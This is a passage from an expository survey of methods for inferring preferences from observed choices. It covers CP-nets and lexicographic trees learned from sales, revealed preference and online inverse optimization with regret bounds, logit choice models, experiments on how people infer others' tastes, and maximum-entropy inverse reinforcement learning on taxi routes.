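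The favourite also leaves most of the net's rules unknown. A ten-feature net in which as many features as possible have two parents contains 35 rules, and the favourite reveals ten of them. The others apply only when some parent has a setting that the customer wouldn't have chosen, so an observer can learn them only when something she wanted is unavailable. Siler concludes that the results are discouraging for the pizzeria, where the record is short and the menu is nearly always complete. One remedy would be to ask the customer what she would order if particular toppings ran out.

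### One order on a whim

Suppose the customer repeats the first order in the table, with everything in stock, but leaves out the peppers. The two orders differ only in the peppers, so any parents the algorithm tries for peppers have the same settings in both orders, and every table for peppers contains a contradiction. The algorithm therefore returns no net, even though the record about pepperoni is consistent.

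A whim is harder to notice when it contradicts none of her other orders. If she orders a pizza without pepperoni only once and happens to want peppers that night, the algorithm will learn that she likes peppers on pizzas without pepperoni.

Siler expected such inconsistencies in any large record of human choices and suggested searching for a net that fits most of the observations. This search would suit best choices better than comparisons because the forward sweep checks each observation quickly. Another suggestion is to ask the customer which of two conflicting orders is her usual one.

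### When the sold item was not the favourite

Fargier, Gimenez and Mengin (2018), in *Learning Lexicographic Preference Trees from Positive Examples*, drop the assumption that people always buy their favourite item, because advertising may have influenced a buyer or the number of options may have confused her. They assume only that she is more likely to buy an item the higher it is in her ranking. The learner then looks for the ranking that places the sold items as high as possible on average.

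The rankings are *lexicographic*, like the order of words in a dictionary. As with ILASP's priority levels, a less important feature matters only when the more important ones tie. In a lexicographic preference tree, the order of importance and the preferred settings can depend on the settings of more important features. A tree can also treat several features as one.

The 1,000 pizza orders show what this adds. They consisted of 700 pizzas with basil, 270 with anchovies and 30 with both.

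| Kind of ranking | Best to worst | Average rank of the sold pizzas |
|---|---|---|
| Basil matters most, and anchovies are always worse than none | basil, both, plain, anchovies | 1.84 |
| Basil matters most, and anchovies are better than none only without it | basil, both, anchovies, plain | 1.57 |
| Basil and anchovies treated as one feature | basil, anchovies, both, plain | 1.33 |

The first ranking is the best one that ignores conditions, but it puts the second most popular pizza last. To find this ranking, the learner only has to count orders. For each topping, it takes the more common setting (with basil in 730 orders, without anchovies in 700), and it puts the topping with the higher count first. Fargier and colleagues prove that this method always gives the lowest average rank among unconditional rankings of yes/no features. For trees, they use a greedy algorithm that uses similar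 counts to choose the most important feature, splits the sales by that feature's settings if enough remain in each part, and repeats.

They also prove that the greedy algorithm recovers the true tree exactly if the sales frequencies of all possible items follow the true ranking without ties. No shop could meet this condition when items have many features, because at most one possible item could have no sales. Fargier and colleagues tested the algorithm on 27,088 cars of one type sold by Renault, described by 48 features. Even with only two settings per feature, there would be about 280 trillion possible cars.

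In the test, the software received the features of a sold car one at a time in random order and predicted each from those it had already received. It predicted correctly 78.2% of the time with a single tree and one feature per node, and 88.0% of the time with up to three features per node and the cars divided into three groups of similar vehicles.

This method's assumption fails when shortages are systematic. If the algorithm were given the orders of the diner whose kitchen kept running out of steak, it would rank soup first, as the log-linear model did. Fargier and colleagues mention unavailable items as one reason people buy something other than their favourite, but the algorithm has no record of what was available.

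Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues (2022), in *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences*, show that the number of sales that is enough to learn from grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. For unconditional rankings of yes/no features, by their formula, about 44,000 sales for 10 features and 60,000 for 100 are enough to keep the average error to at most 5% with 95% confidence. But the error is a share of the whole ranking, so 5% is about 51 places for 10 features and more than 10²⁸ places for 100, and the guarantee is little help in identifying which items belong at the top. They also show that the best unconditional ranking can be found in polynomial time when features have more than two settings, and conjecture that finding the best tree is NP-hard.

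### Sales as best choices under imagined restrictions

*Conditionally Acyclic CO-Networks for Efficient Preferential Optimization* (Gimenez and Mengin, 2023) introduces a more compact relative of the CP-net that keeps what is needed to find best outcomes. It also shows that an optimizer can compress a list of items by encoding each one as the smallest set of fixed settings that makes the forward sweep produce it. For the customer with the seven rules, the favourite has an empty code because the sweep produces it with no settings fixed. The code for a pizza with only pepperoni is "no peppers", and the code for one with only mushrooms is "no pepperoni".

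*Learning Conditional Preference Networks* (Gimenez and Mengin, 2024) uses these codes to learn CP-nets from sales. Its method looks for the net that minimizes the combined length of its description and the encoded sales. In effect, it treats each sale as a best choice under the fewest possible imagined restrictions. An order placed on a whim has a longer code, which adds a little to the total, whereas in Siler's method it could prevent the algorithm from finding any net.

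Tolerating such orders makes the problem harder. If the net must fit every observation, the algorithm can add any feature that passes the test without blocking a later step. With an approximate fit, though, an arrow that improves one table may rule out a better arrow elsewhere, because the two would form a loop. Gimenez and Mengin prove that finding the net with the shortest average code is NP-complete, so they use a local search that adds, removes or reverses one arrow at a time.

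The method doesn't solve the problem of the reversed arrow. If basil depends on anchovies, the 270 pizzas with only anchovies have codes of length 1 and the 30 with both toppings have codes of length 2, for a total of 330 fixed settings. If anchovies depend on basil, all 300 pizzas have codes of length 1, so the total is 300. A learner that minimizes this total will choose the second net even if the first produced the sales.

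Gimenez and Mengin tested the method on three Renault sales histories with between 44 and 87 features. With the cars again divided into three groups, the CP-nets predicted between 88.4% and 92.8% of the settings correctly and did better than lexicographic trees. Bayesian networks were more accurate on the two smaller histories but up to a hundred times slower. On the largest, they didn't finish within 72 hours. A CP-net took at most 3 milliseconds to make a recommendation.

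They also tried learning an ordinary Bayesian network first and converting it into a CP-net, by making the most probable setting in each row of its tables the preferred one. Without dividing the cars into groups, the accuracy was:

| Sales history | CP-net learned directly | CP-net converted from a Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| 48 features | 84.71% | 84.77% |
| 44 features | 87.16% | 87.13% |
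| 87 features | 91.14% | 90.10% |

On two of the three histories, ordinary probabilistic learning did as well as a method designed for preferences. But the test measures how well a model predicts the rest of a car from settings the buyer chose, not from settings that a shortage forced on a buyer who would have chosen something else. Among the pizzeria's customers who chose anchovies, 10% also chose basil. A model that has learned this figure would do well in such a test whether its arrow points from anchovies to basil or from basil to anchovies.

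## A shopper with a budget: recovering values from purchases

Sales records like the pizzeria's list what people bought but not what they paid. Prices make a purchase more informative because they show what else the buyer could have had for the same money. Economists have used prices this way since Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. He proposed that if a shopper buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much as the second. The baskets she can afford are her feasible set, and the one she buys is her best choice.

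### When purchases fit some value function

Some purchase records fit no sensible value function. On Monday, good A costs 2 and good B costs 1, and a shopper with a budget of 2 buys one unit of A. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and with the same budget she buys one unit of B. She could have afforded Tuesday's basket plus half a unit of A on Monday, and Monday's basket plus half a unit of B on Tuesday. If she always prefers more to less, she must like each basket better than the other, which is impossible.

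Such contradictions can also form a longer loop, in which the first basket is preferred to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. In the 1960s Sydney Afriat showed that some value function explains a finite list of purchases exactly when the list contains no loops of any length. This function can always be chosen to rise with every good, consist of linear pieces, and be concave, meaning that further units never add more value than earlier ones.

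The theorem makes it easy to check whether a shopper is consistent. But Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2018; first published 2012) point out in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* that explaining past purchases is easier than predicting new ones.

### Explaining two purchases and predicting a third

Another shopper can buy up to one unit each of A and B. Her purchases on two days are:

| Day | Price of A | Price of B | Budget | A bought | B bought |
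|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Assume her values are linear, so a unit of A is always worth *a* to her and a unit of B is always worth *b*. On day 1, a coin spent on A gave her *a*/2 of value and a coin spent on B would have given her *b*. She spent everything on A, so *a*/2 is at least *b*. On day 2, she bought all the B she could before spending the rest on A, so *b* is at least *a*/3. The ratio *a*/*b* therefore lies between 2 and 3.

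An observer could not have found this range by counting units or comparing spending. The shopper bought 1.67 units of A for every unit of B, which is below the range, and spent four times as much on A as on B, which is above it. Both ratios depend on the prices and budgets she faced.

If we don't assume that values are linear, we can infer less from the two purchases. They fit a shopper who always values a unit of A at 2.5 times a unit of B. They also fit a shopper who values B at 1 per unit, the first two thirds of a unit of A at 2.9 per unit, and the rest of A at 2.1 per unit. If A costs 2.25 on day 3, B costs 1 and the budget is 2.25, the first shopper will buy only A, while the second will buy two thirds of a unit of A and three quarters of a unit of B.

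According to Zadimoghaddam and Roth, Beigman and Vohra proved in 2006 that if the shopper could have any increasing value function, no finite number of purchases can guarantee useful predictions in general, because this class of functions has infinite fat-shattering dimension. This means that for any number n, there is a set of n shopping trips for which every pattern of high and low results is matched by some function in the class, with a fixed gap between high and low. The results of some trips then needn't constrain the others. Afriat's theorem doesn't help, because the functions it provides can have as many pieces as there are purchases and tend to overfit. Beigman and Vohra also showed that prediction becomes possible if one limits how abruptly the shopper's purchases can change.

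### Bounds for every pair of goods

Zadimoghaddam and Roth restrict the value functions instead. In their simplest case, values are linear and each good is available up to one unit. The shopper can then easily find the best basket by ranking the goods by value per unit of money and buying them in that order until the money runs out. This leaves at most one good partly bought.

Their learning algorithm applies the reasoning from the two-day example to every pair of goods:

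1. For each pair *i* and *j*, start with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of infinity on the ratio of their values, vᵢ/vⱼ.
2. If the shopper buys more of *i* than of *j*, raise the lower bound to the price ratio pᵢ/pⱼ, unless it is already higher. If she buys more of *j*, lower the upper bound to pᵢ/pⱼ, unless it is already lower.
3. To predict a purchase at new prices, take any values that satisfy all the bounds and find the best basket for them.

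Step 2 is valid because a shopper who buys more of *i* than of *j* could have bought a little less of *i* and a little more of *j*. If *j* had offered more value for money, she would have done so.

Suppose that prices and budgets are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. For n goods, Zadimoghaddam and Roth prove that

m = (n²/δ) × ln(n²/δ)

purchases are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned values then predict the right basket on at least a share 1 − δ of future trips. For ten goods and δ = 5%, this comes to about 15,200 purchases, and for twenty goods to about 71,900.

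For each pair, the proof takes a slice of price ratios just below the true value ratio, just wide enough that a random trip has a chance of δ/n² of falling inside it with the shopper buying more of *i*. A single such trip pushes the lower bound into the slice. The chance that all m trips miss it is at most (1 − δ/n²)^m, which is no more than δ/n² for the m given above. Each pair has a similar slice above the true ratio, and there are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the chance of missing at least one slice is at most δ. If the trips have hit every slice, only price ratios inside the slices can still cause a mistake, and the total chance that a new trip falls into one of the slices that way is at most δ.

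The guarantee covers only trips from the same distribution. If the shop uses only the two sets of prices in the table, the bounds stay at 2 and 3. This does no harm until the shop introduces a price ratio of 2.5, because we can't predict the shopper's choice at that ratio from the old purchases.

The algorithm also extends to goods whose value declines with quantity. It cuts each good into k slices and compares slices instead of whole goods, which replaces n with n(k + 2) in the formula. With ten goods in ten slices each, the formula gives about 3.6 million purchases, ignoring constant factors.

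The pairwise method is wasteful, because ten goods have 45 value ratios but nine of them determine the rest. *Online Convex Optimization Perspective for Learning from Dynamically Revealed Preferences* (Chen and Kılınç-Karzan, 2021) describes a better approach that Balcan and co-authors found in 2014. They treated shopping as structured prediction, the kind of problem that the margin methods for Markov logic solve. The input is a set of prices and a budget, and the output is a basket. The resulting algorithm needs fewer purchases when values are linear and also handles some kinds of nonlinear values.

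Balcan and co-authors also studied learners who can choose the prices. In the two-good example, such a learner would price A at 2.5 and B at 1 and give the shopper a budget of 2.5. If she buys only A, the value ratio is at least 2.5, and if she buys B first, it is at most 2.5. Ten such days would reduce the width of the range from 1 to about 0.001.

### From budgets to other constraints

A budget is one linear constraint, but inverse optimization also covers problems with many constraints and some yes-or-no decisions, such as hospital rosters and delivery routes. In round t, Xₜ is the feasible set and xₜ is the best choice from it. The vector c contains values that might explain the choices.

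When all the data are available in advance, one can measure how badly c explains a choice by its shortfall:

ℓₜ(c) = (highest value of c·x over all x in Xₜ) − c·xₜ.

This is the value the person would have given up by choosing xₜ if c were her true values. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when c makes xₜ a best choice. It is also convex in c, so any local minimum of the total over all choices is a global minimum.

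For the two shopping days, let w be the value of A and 1 − w the value of B. Making the values add up to 1 excludes the trivial answer that everything is worth 0. The shortfall on day 1 is 1 − 1.5w if w is below 2/3, and zero otherwise. On day 2 it is 4w/3 − 1 if w is above 3/4, and zero otherwise. Both shortfalls are zero when w is between 2/3 and 3/4, which again means that A is worth between 2 and 3 times as much as B.

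The same range has a geometric explanation. As in the example of soup and bread, the values consistent with a choice form a cone. Gupta and Zhang (2020), in *Decomposition and Adaptive Sampling for Data-Driven Inverse Linear Optimization*, show that the cone's edges come from the constraints that the choice meets exactly. Each purchase uses the whole budget, so the price vectors (2, 1) and (3, 1) are edges of the two cones. The values that fit both purchases are exactly those whose direction lies between the two price vectors.

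### Learning one purchase at a time

A recommendation service can't wait for all the data. Bärmann, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization*, study a learner who has to act in every round. It sees the feasible set, recommends the basket x̄ₜ that is best under its current values, and then sees the basket xₜ that the shopper chooses. If the values are nonnegative and add up to 1, the learner can update them good by good:

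new weight = old weight × (1 − η × (amount recommended − amount chosen) / D),

where D is the largest difference for any good in that round and η is a step size. The learner then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The weight of a good falls if the learner recommended too much of it and rises if it recommended too little.

If the two days from the table alternate for 100 rounds, the prescribed step size is √(ln 2/100), or about 0.083. The learner starts with equal weights, so at prices of 2 and 1 it recommends a full unit of B and half a unit of A. The shopper buys only A, and the update raises the ratio of A's weight to B's from 1 to 1.14. At prices of 3 and 1 the learner's recommendation is already right, so the weights stay the same. After six mistakes, the ratio reaches 2.15 and the learner makes no more.

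Bärmann and colleagues prove that for n goods the average regret over T rounds is at most

2K√(ln n / T),

where K is the largest amount by which two feasible baskets can differ in any one good. The bound is about 0.17 per round in the example, or 17 in total. If the shopper's true ratio is 2.9, the six mistakes cost her only 0.69 altogether, so the guarantee is very cautious here. It depends little on the number of goods. With K = 1, an average regret of at most 5% of the value of all the goods together takes about 3,700 rounds for 10 goods and 7,400 for 100.

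A second version of the method allows negative values. It subtracts a multiple of x̄ₜ − xₜ from the current values, as the perceptron does, and moves the result back into a set of permitted values. Both versions were standard algorithms for online learning. Applying them to this problem requires an optimizer to find x̄ₜ. They also work for whole-number decisions if the optimizer can handle them.

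### Regret that stops growing

Under these bounds the average regret shrinks, but the total can still grow with the square root of T. This is the best possible rate for online linear problems in general. However, observing a best choice gives more information than the feedback in the general problem, and later methods use that information.

The first of them tracked the region of values that could still be correct and cut away part of it after each mistake. This reduced the growth of total regret to the logarithm of T, but the region accumulated constraints over the rounds. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, estimated that in round T one such method needs on the order of d⁵T³ operations or more, where d is the number of features. Their own method has a total regret of order d ln T, and its computation per round doesn't increase over time.

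In 2026 several papers removed the dependence on T. The table compares bounds for the case where the vector of true values and every basket have length at most 1, so the loss in any round is at most 2.

| Method | Total regret after T rounds | With 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | at most 6√T | no limit |
| Variable metric, September 2026 | at most about 21d | about 2,080 |
| Matrix weights, September 2026 | at most 2²¹√d on average | about 21 million |
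| Revocable metric, October 2026 | at most 13√d | 130 |
| Minimum for any method | √d on average | 10 |

The first row is the bound of Bärmann and colleagues. With 100 features, it is lower than the October bound for about the first 470 rounds, so the newer bound is better only in longer runs.

The second row comes from *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* by Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026). Their learner keeps a matrix that records how much it has learned about each direction in the space of values. It takes long steps in unfamiliar directions and short ones in familiar directions. The proof tracks the squared distance between the learner's values and the true ones, measured with this matrix. In each round, the squared distance falls by at least a fixed multiple of the regret, minus a term that is larger for unfamiliar directions. There are only d independent directions,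 and Cai and colleagues show that the sum of these terms stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are. Since a squared distance can't be negative, the total regret is limited too.

*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) achieves the best possible growth in d, but with an enormous constant and a number of optimizations per round that can grow exponentially with d. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) achieves the same growth with a practical amount of computation. In the method of Cai and colleagues, the learner never erases its record of how familiar a direction is, so it has to add to that record cautiously. Gupta and colleagues have the learner add much more to the record, then cancel it once the learner's estimated values have moved far enough in that direction.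 Without cancellation, if the same direction kept coming up, each step would be 8/9 as long as the last, so all the steps together would cover only nine times the length of the first, and the learner could stop short of the true values.

An automated system built on Google's Gemini 4 model found the proof. Gupta and colleagues checked it and provide a version verified by the proof-checking program Lean. They leave open whether a method can achieve this regret without the computation per round growing with T.

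The minimum in the last row comes from a simple example. A person likes or dislikes each of d features with the same strength, 1/√d. In each of the first d rounds, she chooses between one new feature and its opposite. Her earlier choices carry no information about the new feature, so the learner can only guess. Half the guesses are wrong on average, and each wrong guess adds a loss of 2/√d, so the average total loss over the d rounds is √d. These results don't contradict Shivaswamy and Joachims, who showed that no method of coactive learning can beat the square root of T in general, because that kind of worst case needs new features to keep arriving and ends when the number of features is fixed.

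*Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* obtains a regret of order d log d for feasible sets with a special exchange structure, as when someone must pick exactly three dishes out of ten. A finite total regret still allows infinitely many mistakes if they become small enough, and limiting their number requires further assumptions. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) guarantees finitely many mistakes when choices come in whole numbers and the best option always beats the others by a minimum margin.

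### Right purchases from wrong values

None of these guarantees implies that the learner finds the shopper's true values. In the example with alternating prices, the learner ends with a ratio of 2.15 whether the true ratio is 2.1 or 2.9. Its recommendations are perfect in both cases, so it has no mistakes left to learn from.

The error can be much larger. Bärmann and colleagues give an example with two features, where the person values only the second and the first is never available. A learner that puts 99% of the weight on the first feature still makes the best choice every time. In a shop, the first feature could be a product that is always out of stock.

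A recommendation service can correct wrong values when a new product arrives or prices change, and the regret bounds include the losses from the mistakes that lead to those corrections. The bounds hold even if an opponent picks the feasible sets to cause as many mistakes as possible. But they don't apply when a company uses the learned values to decide which product to stock, or when an economist uses them to estimate how much a price rise would hurt the shopper. The shopper's purchases may never have tested the values that these decisions and estimates depend on.

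### Noisy records and occasional whims

Suppose now that the shopper buys the same amounts as before, but the purchases are recorded with error, as 0.9 units of A and 0.2 of B on day 1, and 0.7 of A and 0.9 of B on day 2. Each recorded basket uses up the budget exactly and contains some of both goods. With linear values, such a basket is a best choice only if the two goods offer equal value for money, so the day 1 record implies a ratio of exactly 2 and the day 2 record a ratio of exactly 3. Minimizing the total shortfall gives a ratio of 2, although the true ratio could be anywhere between 2 and 3.

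Gupta and Zhang describe this problem for linear inverse optimization in general, where noise can reduce a wide range of possible values to a single wrong direction. To address it, they assume that the true choices lie at corners of the feasible set, where linear problems always have a best solution. Their method first finds the corners that best fit the noisy records and can all be optimal for the same values, then works out the range of such values. In the example, the nearest corners are the baskets the shopper really bought, so the method recovers the range from 2 to 3. It then picks the values in the range closest to a prior estimate.

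Computational tests of the method included learning customers' preferences from noisy choices. A fairly small number of different feasible sets was generally enough for reasonable predictions. The method needed considerably fewer observations when each new feasible set was chosen to narrow the range of possible values. A shop could do this by varying its prices, which isn't possible for an observer who has only old receipts.

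An alternative is to look for values whose best baskets are as close as possible to the recorded ones. Shortfalls are easy to minimize, but Gupta and Zhang cite 2018 work by Aswani and co-authors showing that doing so can lead to wrong values even with unlimited noisy data. Minimizing the distance between baskets avoids this, but it can be impractical to compute. Chen and Kılınç-Karzan report that the same work proved the noisy problem NP-hard in general.

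Whims cause a different problem, because the record is accurate but the choice isn't the best one. On a third day, A costs 4, B costs 1 and the budget is 4. With a value ratio between 2 and 3, the shopper should buy B first, but she spends everything on A. The pairwise algorithm raises its lower bound to 4, which is above its upper bound of 3, and no values satisfy both. Later purchases can't fix this, because the bounds only tighten. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) points out the same weakness in methods that cut away regions of possible values, since a single poor choice can make these methods discard the true values.

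The online methods that adjust their values gradually tolerate a shopper's mistakes better. Sakaue and colleagues prove a regret bound for imperfect choosers that adds a term of order √(Δ d ln T), where Δ is the total value the shopper loses through her mistakes. Regret here is measured against what she actually bought, not the best she could have bought.

Birge, Li and Sun (2022), in *Learning from Stochastically Revealed Preference*, allow values to vary between purchases, as if each purchase came from a different customer. Each purchase still gives a range of possible values, but the ranges may have no value in common, so Birge and colleagues estimate how values are distributed across customers. If only finitely many combinations of prices and budgets occur, the error in predicting the basket of a customer with average tastes shrinks roughly in proportion to n log T/√T. The method uses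 a probability model for customers' values but assumes that each customer chooses the best basket given those values.

### When the budget or the shelves are unknown

The online method of Bärmann and colleagues requires knowing the full feasible set, but a shop usually doesn't know how much money a customer has, even though it knows its own prices.

Not knowing the shopper's budget does little harm to learning. The pairwise algorithm uses only prices and quantities to tighten its bounds, and needs the budget only to predict the next basket. In the linear model, the observer can often work out past budgets too. The shopper bought two thirds of a unit of A on day 2 and would have bought more with any money left over, so her budget must have been exactly what she spent.

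If the observer has to guess the shopper's budget, a low guess is safer than a high one. A basket that is the best of everything she could afford is also the best of any smaller set that contains it, so treating her spending as her budget may lose some information but never leads to a false inequality. If the observer instead assumes that she had 3 to spend on day 1, she appears to have turned down a free unit of B, which implies that B is worth nothing to her. Freedman and colleagues gave the opposite advice, to err toward assuming too many options, but most mistakes of either kind did no harm in their experiments with routes.

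Empty shelves are a more serious problem because receipts don't record them. A shopper who values A at only 1.5 times as much as B would have made the same two purchases if the shop had run out of B on day 1. An observer who doesn't know about the shortage will conclude that the ratio is at least 2. A later purchase may expose the mistake, for example if she buys B first when A costs 1.8 times as much. But if the price ratio never falls below 2, nothing in the record will contradict the observer's conclusion.

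One can also learn constraints from choices if the values are known. Bärmann and colleagues discuss this case briefly, and Sakaue cites a 2025 paper by Ren and co-authors on learning feasible sets from decisions with known objectives. Learning values and constraints together requires further assumptions, because otherwise an observer could explain any record by supposing that each basket was the only one available.

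Sometimes the recorded choices show that the assumed constraints are wrong. *You Are What You Eat* (Ahmadi, Dai and Ghobadi, 2022) compares two-day food records from a survey of nearly 10,000 Americans with the limits of DASH, an eating plan for people with high blood pressure. Most respondents broke the limits in most categories, but the method still treats the limits as fixed. For each group of people with similar diets, it finds a permitted diet close to what they eat and an objective that makes that diet optimal. This is a sensible way to recommend a healthier diet that people might accept. It is less convincing as a measure of their tastes, because someone who eats twice the permitted amount of salt wasn't choosing under that limit.

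## Choosers who make random errors: sweets, taxi routes and logical rules

In the shopping example, the pairwise algorithm could not find values that fit the choices after a single whim. The online methods worked better, but they don't model how often people have whims or how large the resulting mistakes are. Economists and psychologists do so by assuming that people pick whatever seems best at the moment, and that chance affects how good each option seems. This puts an optimizer inside a probability model, which is the most direct reply to Brafman's prediction.

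### Values plus random errors

In *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, McFadden (1972) developed the version that economists now use most. Each option j in a person's feasible set has a value Vⱼ to her, and she chooses the option with the highest Vⱼ + εⱼ. The error εⱼ changes between occasions and can stand for a mood, an oversight or something about the option that the observer didn't record.

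Suppose that the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of an error below z is exp(−e^(−z)). We can then work out how often she chooses option 1:

1. Suppose ε₁ equals z. Option 1 beats option k if εₖ is below z + V₁ − Vₖ, which has probability exp(−e^(−z) × e^(Vₖ − V₁)).
2. Multiply these probabilities over all the rivals, then multiply by the density of z, which is e^(−z) × exp(−e^(−z)). The exponents add up, and the product is e^(−z) × exp(−S e^(−z)), where S is the sum of e^(Vₖ − V₁) over all the options, including option 1.
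3. Integrate over z. Substituting t = e^(−z) turns this into the integral of exp(−St) from zero to infinity, which is 1/S.

Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/S by exp(V₁) gives the *logit* formula:

P(option 1) = exp(V₁) / (exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + …).

The lecture notes *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) derive the formula for two options, then extend it to any number using the fact that the best of several rivals also has a Gumbel error.

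This is the log-linear model again, with a normalizing sum over the feasible set, so evenings when soup was the only option don't affect the learned values. Although every choice results from an optimization, the learner can use the standard algorithm for log-linear models if someone recorded the menus.

The same likelihood covers both careful and careless people. If a diner takes steak over soup on nine evenings out of ten, the estimated difference in value is log 9, or about 2.2. If she takes soup once in 10,000 evenings, the estimate is about 9.2. The estimate becomes infinite only if she never errs, because the likelihood then keeps rising as the difference grows.

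In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, a survey of such models, McFadden (1976) warned that researchers can use or misuse the formula without any theory of choice. A good fit doesn't establish that the weights represent anyone's values. Interpreting them that way depends on the assumptions about the errors.

### Red buses and identical cameras

Under the logit formula, the ratio of the probabilities of choosing two options is exp(V₁ − V₂), whatever else is on the menu. Economists call this property *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. It lets an observer apply a difference in value learned from one menu to every other menu. The psychologist Duncan Luce took the property as an axiom, and *Conditional Logit Models* also derives the formula from Luce's axioms, without mentioning errors.

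The property can also make the formula's predictions plainly wrong. In a well-known example of McFadden's, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. We would expect the commuter to keep driving half the time, but the formula gives each of the three options a probability of one third. *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* (Wise and Hausman, 1978) calls the property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations".

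Preference rules run into this problem because they often concern interchangeable objects. Suppose twenty firefighters are at a fire and the screen has room for one video. Half the time the operator wants no video, and otherwise she picks a firefighter at random and shows that firefighter's camera. If w is the coverage weight, the logit model gives the blank screen a probability of 1/(1 + 20e^w), which equals one half when w is about −3. This estimate suggests that she dislikes video. At a fire with a single firefighter, the model would predict that she shows the camera only 5% of the time, but she would actually show it half the time.

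The mistake comes from giving each of the twenty displays an independent error, as if she reconsidered the merits of video twenty times. Wise and Hausman's alternative, the *probit* model, uses normally distributed errors that can be correlated, so similar options can have similar errors. Its choice probabilities have no simple formula, so software usually has to approximate them by simulation.

### Sweets and electric shocks

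*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) tested whether people reason about each other's choices in line with this model. The paper's model starts with a range of possible values for each item. It uses the logit formula to compute the probability of the observed choice under each combination of values, then updates the probabilities of the combinations by Bayes' rule. Lucas and colleagues had used essentially the same model for the children and the squirrel puppet.

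In a simplified example, each kind of sweet is worth either 1 or 2 to the chooser, and the probability of 2 is 40% before the observer sees anything. The value of a bag is the sum of the values of its sweets. The observer wants to know whether the chooser likes sweet X:

| Bag chosen | Bags turned down | Probability that X is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and X | B and X | 40% |
| A and X | B | 45% |
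| X | A | 51% |
| X | A; B | 56% |

The first choice leaves the probability at 40%, because both bags contain X. In the second, the chooser may just have wanted two sweets instead of one.

For the main experiment, Jern and colleagues drew up 47 choices among one to five bags, with up to five kinds of sweet. They asked 43 students to rank the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked sweet X. Another 42 students ranked the same choices with electric shocks in place of sweets, judging how well the chooser tolerated shock X. After excluding five outliers, the researchers compared the average rankings with the model's, without fitting any of its parameters to the students' answers. The rank correlation was 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, an earlier report of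 the experiment by Jern, Lucas and Kemp, gives the average error for sweets as 2.3 places out of 47.

If every bag contains X, the choice reveals nothing about X, and neither does taking the only bag available. The model ranks these cases equally, but the students ranked the single-bag cases lower, perhaps because it was more obvious that nobody had chosen anything.

In older psychological accounts, an observer infers a preference directly from features of a choice, without a model of how people choose. The observer might reason, for example, that the more bags someone turned down, the more she must like what she took. To represent this approach, Jern and colleagues listed ten such features and fitted a weight to each. The fitted formula did worse than the logit model for sweets even with all ten features, but for shocks it needed only two to do better.

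A formula with fitted weights has an advantage on the data used to fit it, so they also fitted the formula to 37 of the choices, used five more to select features, and tested it on the remaining five. Over 500 random splits, its average correlation was 0.77 for sweets and 0.69 for shocks, compared with 0.98 and 0.90 for the logit model. A version that penalized large weights reached 0.85 for sweets and 0.88 for shocks. So the evidence against the feature account is strong for sweets but weak for shocks, where a single feature also described 21 of the 39 students better than the logit model did.

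Features of a choice can also conflict. Lee takes a bag with X and A and turns down two other bags of two sweets each. Rachel takes a bag with only X and turns down two bags of one sweet each. Lee gave up more sweets, which suggests that he likes X more, but Rachel took nothing besides X, which suggests that she does. The psychologist Darren Newtson had found in 1974 that people infer a stronger preference from choices like Rachel's, which his principles couldn't explain. In the logit model, if X is the chooser's favourite, no other single sweet can have a higher value than Rachel's bag, but two other sweets together may have a higher value than Lee's. Her choice is therefore slightly better evidence of a liking for X. On average, the 20 people whom Jern and colleagues asked about this pair agreed.

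### Does repeating a choice add anything?

When people make random errors, seeing the same choice again adds information, which it would not if they always took the best option. In the simplified example, one choice of X over A makes it 51% probable that X is worth 2, and three such choices raise this to 70%.

Jern and colleagues asked 30 people to compare eight pairs of choices that would be equally informative if choosers were perfect maximizers. In some pairs, the two sides differed only in how often someone made the same choice. In all eight, participants on average judged the side that the logit model predicted to be better evidence. The participants evidently don't expect others to choose perfectly, at least among sweets. Jern and colleagues point out that nobody would expect random errors in a choice between $10 and $20, so the right amount of error to assume depends on the situation.

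The people in these experiments judged invented choosers, who had no real preferences to recover. The results therefore support the model as a description of human inference, but they can't show that the inferences would be correct. They also depend little on the exact error distribution. Replacing logit with probit changed the correlation for sweets from 0.98 to 0.97 and left the one for shocks at 0.90. That is reassuring for ranking choices, but a ranking doesn't test the size of the inferred values.

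### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Each student could see all the available bags at a glance, but a taxi driver has too many possible routes to list. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) tried to learn what drivers care about from the routes they take. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring rewards from sequences of actions. Here each outcome is a complete route, and its value is minus the sum of the penalties for its roads and turns.

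They reached the log-linear formula without assuming errors in the drivers' values. They required the model's average feature counts, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, to equal the averages in the drivers' routes. Many probability distributions over routes meet this condition. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread, because it adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the counts. That distribution is

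P(route) = exp(−cost of the route) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all routes to the destination.

Because the averages match, the model's routes are worth as much to the drivers, on average, as their own routes, provided the drivers' true values are a weighted sum of the same features. This holds even if the learned weights are wrong.

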